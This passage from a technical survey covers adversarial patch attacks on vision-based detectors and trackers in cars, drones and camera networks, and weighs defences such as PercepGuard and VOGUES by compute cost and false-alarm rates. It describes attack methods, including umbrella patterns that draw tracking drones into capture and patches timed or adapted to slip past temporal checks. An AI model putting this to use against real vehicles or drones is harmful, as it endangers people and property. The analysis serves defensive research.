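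*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a more serious failure, in which an altered stop sign disrupted perception continuously as the car approached. The same happened when there was also severe sun glare.

### Checking whether an object moves like its label

A defence can also use movement to look for attacks. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits the class the detector gave it. For example, a "person" who stays in the middle of the picture while the car carrying the camera drives at 40 mph is probably the back of another vehicle.

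PercepGuard never looks at the pixels. It uses a recurrent neural network, which updates a stored summary g each time a new box arrives:

gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁)

Here bᵢ holds the position, height and width of the object's box in frame i, and R is the trained network. A final layer turns the summary into a class, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's. The network has 50 memory units and about 11,000 parameters, so each update takes roughly 11,000 multiplications per object, which is negligible compared with the detector's computation.

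On BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, PercepGuard caught nearly all ordinary patches that made a car look like a person. It caught 86% of adaptive patches of 60 by 60 pixels, which also changed the shape of the bounding box. When it also used the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, it caught 99%, but that result comes from simulated videos, so the difference isn't purely due to the extra information.

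PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks in road tests with a screen on the back of a truck and a projector in the car behind. Both misses happened at a vehicle speed of 2 mph, which is plausible for a pedestrian. *Fight Fire with Fire* reports an F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 sequences, below the 0.812 to 0.834 for the paper's own defensive patches.

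Man and colleagues say that PercepGuard needs as few as five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But their videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered most of a second. At 30 frames per second, a box moves about a sixth as far between frames, so the network might need retraining or a longer sequence to detect the same movement.

More fundamentally, PercepGuard can't check an object the detector has missed, because there is no box to follow. It therefore doesn't help against attacks that hide an object from the start, which most person-detection research focuses on. Man and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's output with that of another sensor, such as LiDAR.

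*VOGUES* extends this kind of check to attacks on the tracker. It reconstructs the parts of an object, such as a person's limbs, and tests whether they move consistently over time. It reports detecting 96.78% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3.29%. *AD$^2$* (2026) looks for inconsistencies between successive frames and between cameras with overlapping views. Comparing cameras makes sense when the interference affects only one of them, but both can see the same printed patch, so the comparison works only if the patch affects the two views differently.

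### Attacks that remain consistent over time

Attackers can also design attacks for video. *PapMOT* (2025) presents printed patches that disrupt how a tracker links objects across frames. The clothing pattern by Huang, Ren and colleagues targets whole sequences of frames.

The most complete field test is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which used adversarial patterns printed on umbrellas to attack drones that follow a person. These drones keep their distance by keeping the target's box the same size. If the pattern shrinks the box to half its height, the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size, which halves the distance. The strongest patterns keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches and more of their detail becomes visible.

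The researchers first tested this with known tracking models and a drone that an experimenter carried by hand, starting 6 to 12 metres away. With the strongest patterns, the drone came within half a metre in every run on both models tested. Without that design, it never came that close on any of four models. The paper also reports high success rates for getting within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some runs started closer than that.

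Xie and colleagues then tested the umbrellas on three commercial drones whose tracking models they did not know: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. They report that the attack worked on these drones and show demonstrations that ended in capture or a crash. In one recording, the DJI Mini 4 Pro flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5 metres per second. These demonstrations are stronger evidence of a system failure than a missed detection in a photograph.

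They also adapted the attack to temporal defences by making the false box behave more like a real pedestrian. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking models.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

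An ordinary umbrella triggered VOGUES more often than the adapted attack did, so lowering the alarm threshold would mostly add false alarms. The comparison slightly disadvantages VOGUES, because Xie and colleagues had to rebuild part of it and adapt it to follow a single object. The added constraints weakened the attack by at most about 10 percentage points and strengthened it on one model.

Small changes to the boxes can also get past PercepGuard. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes slightly to mislead the car's forecast of where other vehicles will go. PercepGuard detected it in 4 of 400 scenes. The attack targeted LiDAR, but a patch that shifted a camera's boxes in the same way would presumably be just as hard to detect.

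Researchers carried out all of these car and drone tests. The results show what patches can do to products on sale, but not how often criminals or anyone else use patches.

### Checking every tenth frame

Temporal checks on boxes take little compute but miss hidden objects, so an operator may still want a slower defence that examines the pixels. On video, this defence doesn't have to examine every frame, which reduces the compute it needs. If it takes 100 ms per frame and the camera records 30 frames per second, checking every frame takes three seconds of work for each second of video, so each camera needs three processors. Checking every tenth frame takes 0.3 seconds, so one processor can serve three cameras.

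Checking only every ninth frame delays the warning. If a patch appears just after a check, the next one starts nine frames, or 300 ms, later and takes another 100 ms. If the patch is equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle, the average wait for a check is 150 ms and the average time to a warning is 250 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in that time, and 5.6 metres in the worst case. The table compares other intervals.

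| Frames checked | Work per second of video | Average time to a warning | Longest time to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 3.0 s | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Every 3rd | 1.0 s | 133 ms | 167 ms |
| Every 10th | 0.3 s | 250 ms | 400 ms |
| Every 30th | 0.1 s | 583 ms | 1,067 ms |

These times assume that the check catches the patch on its first attempt and runs on its own processor. If the check and the detector share a processor, the check can block the detector for 100 ms, while three new frames arrive.

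Very slow defences leave gaps between checks that are too long to be useful. PatchCleanser takes 672 ms per image on the GPU its developers used, so it could check every 21st frame. PAD takes about 30 seconds, so it could check every 900th, and many people would walk past the camera between checks.

Between checked frames, the system could move the last mask along with the tracked object and grey out the same area in the next nine frames. This takes almost no computation, but the mask will cover the wrong area if the track drifts. A fixed schedule also lets an attacker with a screen show the patch only during the nine unchecked frames, which is long enough to delete a track when R is 6. Choosing one frame at random from each group of ten makes the attack much harder to time.

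### Computing power for 1,000 cameras

A thousand cameras at 30 frames per second produce 30,000 frames every second. The table is based on the times per image that Zheng and colleagues measured in their benchmark, and on the assumption that each processor handles one image at a time and is never idle.

| Defence | Time per image | Processors, every frame | Processors, every tenth frame |
|---|---|---|---|
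| SAC | 44 ms | 1,320 | 132 |
| NutNet | 71 ms | 2,130 | 213 |
| NAPGuard | 459 ms | 13,770 | 1,377 |
| PAD | about 30 s | 900,000 | 90,000 |

Faster hardware, better code and batch processing could reduce these numbers a lot, and the times may include running the detector itself. Even so, the choice of defence matters far more at this scale than it would for one camera. A detector hardened by training needs no extra processors. PercepGuard would need very few, because checking 20 objects per frame on all 1,000 cameras takes about 6.6 billion multiplications per second, a small load for one modern GPU.

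High-resolution cameras increase processing time further. A 4K frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has 48 times as many pixels as the benchmark's images. Cutting it into tiles of 416 by 416 pixels takes 60 tiles, and at 71 ms each NutNet would need 4.3 seconds per frame. Shrinking the frame to 416 pixels wide avoids this delay, but it also shrinks a 100-pixel-wide patch to 11 pixels, smaller than one of NutNet's blocks. Examining only the areas around detected objects is faster, but it would miss a person whom the patch has already hidden from the detector.

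Aerial images can be larger still. An image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels needs 625 tiles, which take about 44 seconds to process at the same speed. That may be fine for a survey that someone analyses the next day, but it is too slow for a drone search for people.

An operator working with aerial images also can't simply choose the most accurate detector, because patches change the ranking. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) ranked detectors on aerial photographs. YOLOv5 came first on clean images and third when patches lay on the targets. When the patches lay beside the targets, it dropped out of the top five and Faster R-CNN came first. An attacker on the ground may be able to use either position.

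### Keeping a defence up to date

A defence can be less accurate at a new site even when nobody is attacking. When Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on real videos, its false-positive rate was 17% after training on simulated driving and 5% after training on real videos. They also advise against using a network trained on American roads in Britain without adjusting it, because pedestrians and oncoming cars appear on different sides of the picture. AntiStyler's best thresholds also varied between datasets. If adjusting one camera takes half an hour, adjusting 1,000 takes 500 hours, though groups of similar cameras could share settings.

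When an operator replaces a detector, a filter in front of it may need only a new test, but replacing a hardened detector requires new training. An operator could run different detectors at different sites so that one patch is less likely to work everywhere, but each detector would need its own training and tests.

New patches are the least predictable reason for an update because attackers can introduce them without warning. Retraining on more varied patches helped in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, so operators should expect to retrain a learned defence regularly and recheck its performance on inputs without patches each time.

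### Why most alarms would be false

Over a full day, the 1,000 cameras produce 2.592 billion frames. Suppose a defence raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clean frames, catches 90% of patched frames, and one frame in a million contains a patch. The last figure is only an assumption, since nobody has measured how common patches are in public. The cameras then record 2,592 patched frames a day, and the defence catches about 2,333 of them. It also raises about 2.59 million false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

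P(patch | alarm) = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

where r is the share of patched frames caught, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of frames with a patch. The result is about 0.09%, or one true alarm in 1,100. For half of the alarms to be true, the defence could raise only one false alarm per 1.1 million clean frames.

Counting frames exaggerates the number of incidents, because neighbouring frames usually show the same thing. If a striped shirt triggers the defence for three seconds, it produces 90 alarms but only one incident. Grouping the false alarms into incidents of this length reduces them from 2.59 million to about 28,800 a day, or 29 per camera. At ten seconds each, reviewing them takes 80 hours, a day's work for ten people.

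Grouping also reduces the number of true alarms. If each patch stays in view for ten seconds, the 2,592 patched frames come from about nine incidents. Even if the defence catches all nine, only 0.03% of the grouped alarms are true. Grouping reduces the work by a factor of 90 but lowers the share of true alarms, because the real attacks in this example last longer than the false alarms.

If errors were independent, requiring an alarm in two consecutive frames would cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million. But a shirt that triggers the defence in one frame will probably trigger it in the next, and with false alarms in runs of 90 frames, the rule would remove only about 1% of them. Requiring alarms to last five seconds would work better, since it would remove every three-second false alarm and keep the ten-second attacks. It would also delay each warning by five seconds,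 which might be acceptable in a guarded building but would make the warning useless in a car.

Checking every tenth frame saves computation but barely reduces the review work. A three-second incident still includes nine checked frames, so it produces an alarm. To get fewer incidents, the operator needs a defence that makes fewer mistakes or a way to recognise repeated ones. For example, the software could group all alarms from the same poster into one if someone has checked that the poster isn't the patch.

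The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also lower than published rates. DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 2.4% of clean COCO images, a rate that would produce 62 million false alarms a day on these cameras before grouping. PercepGuard's rate is 5% per tracked object rather than per frame, which gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when ten independent objects are in view.
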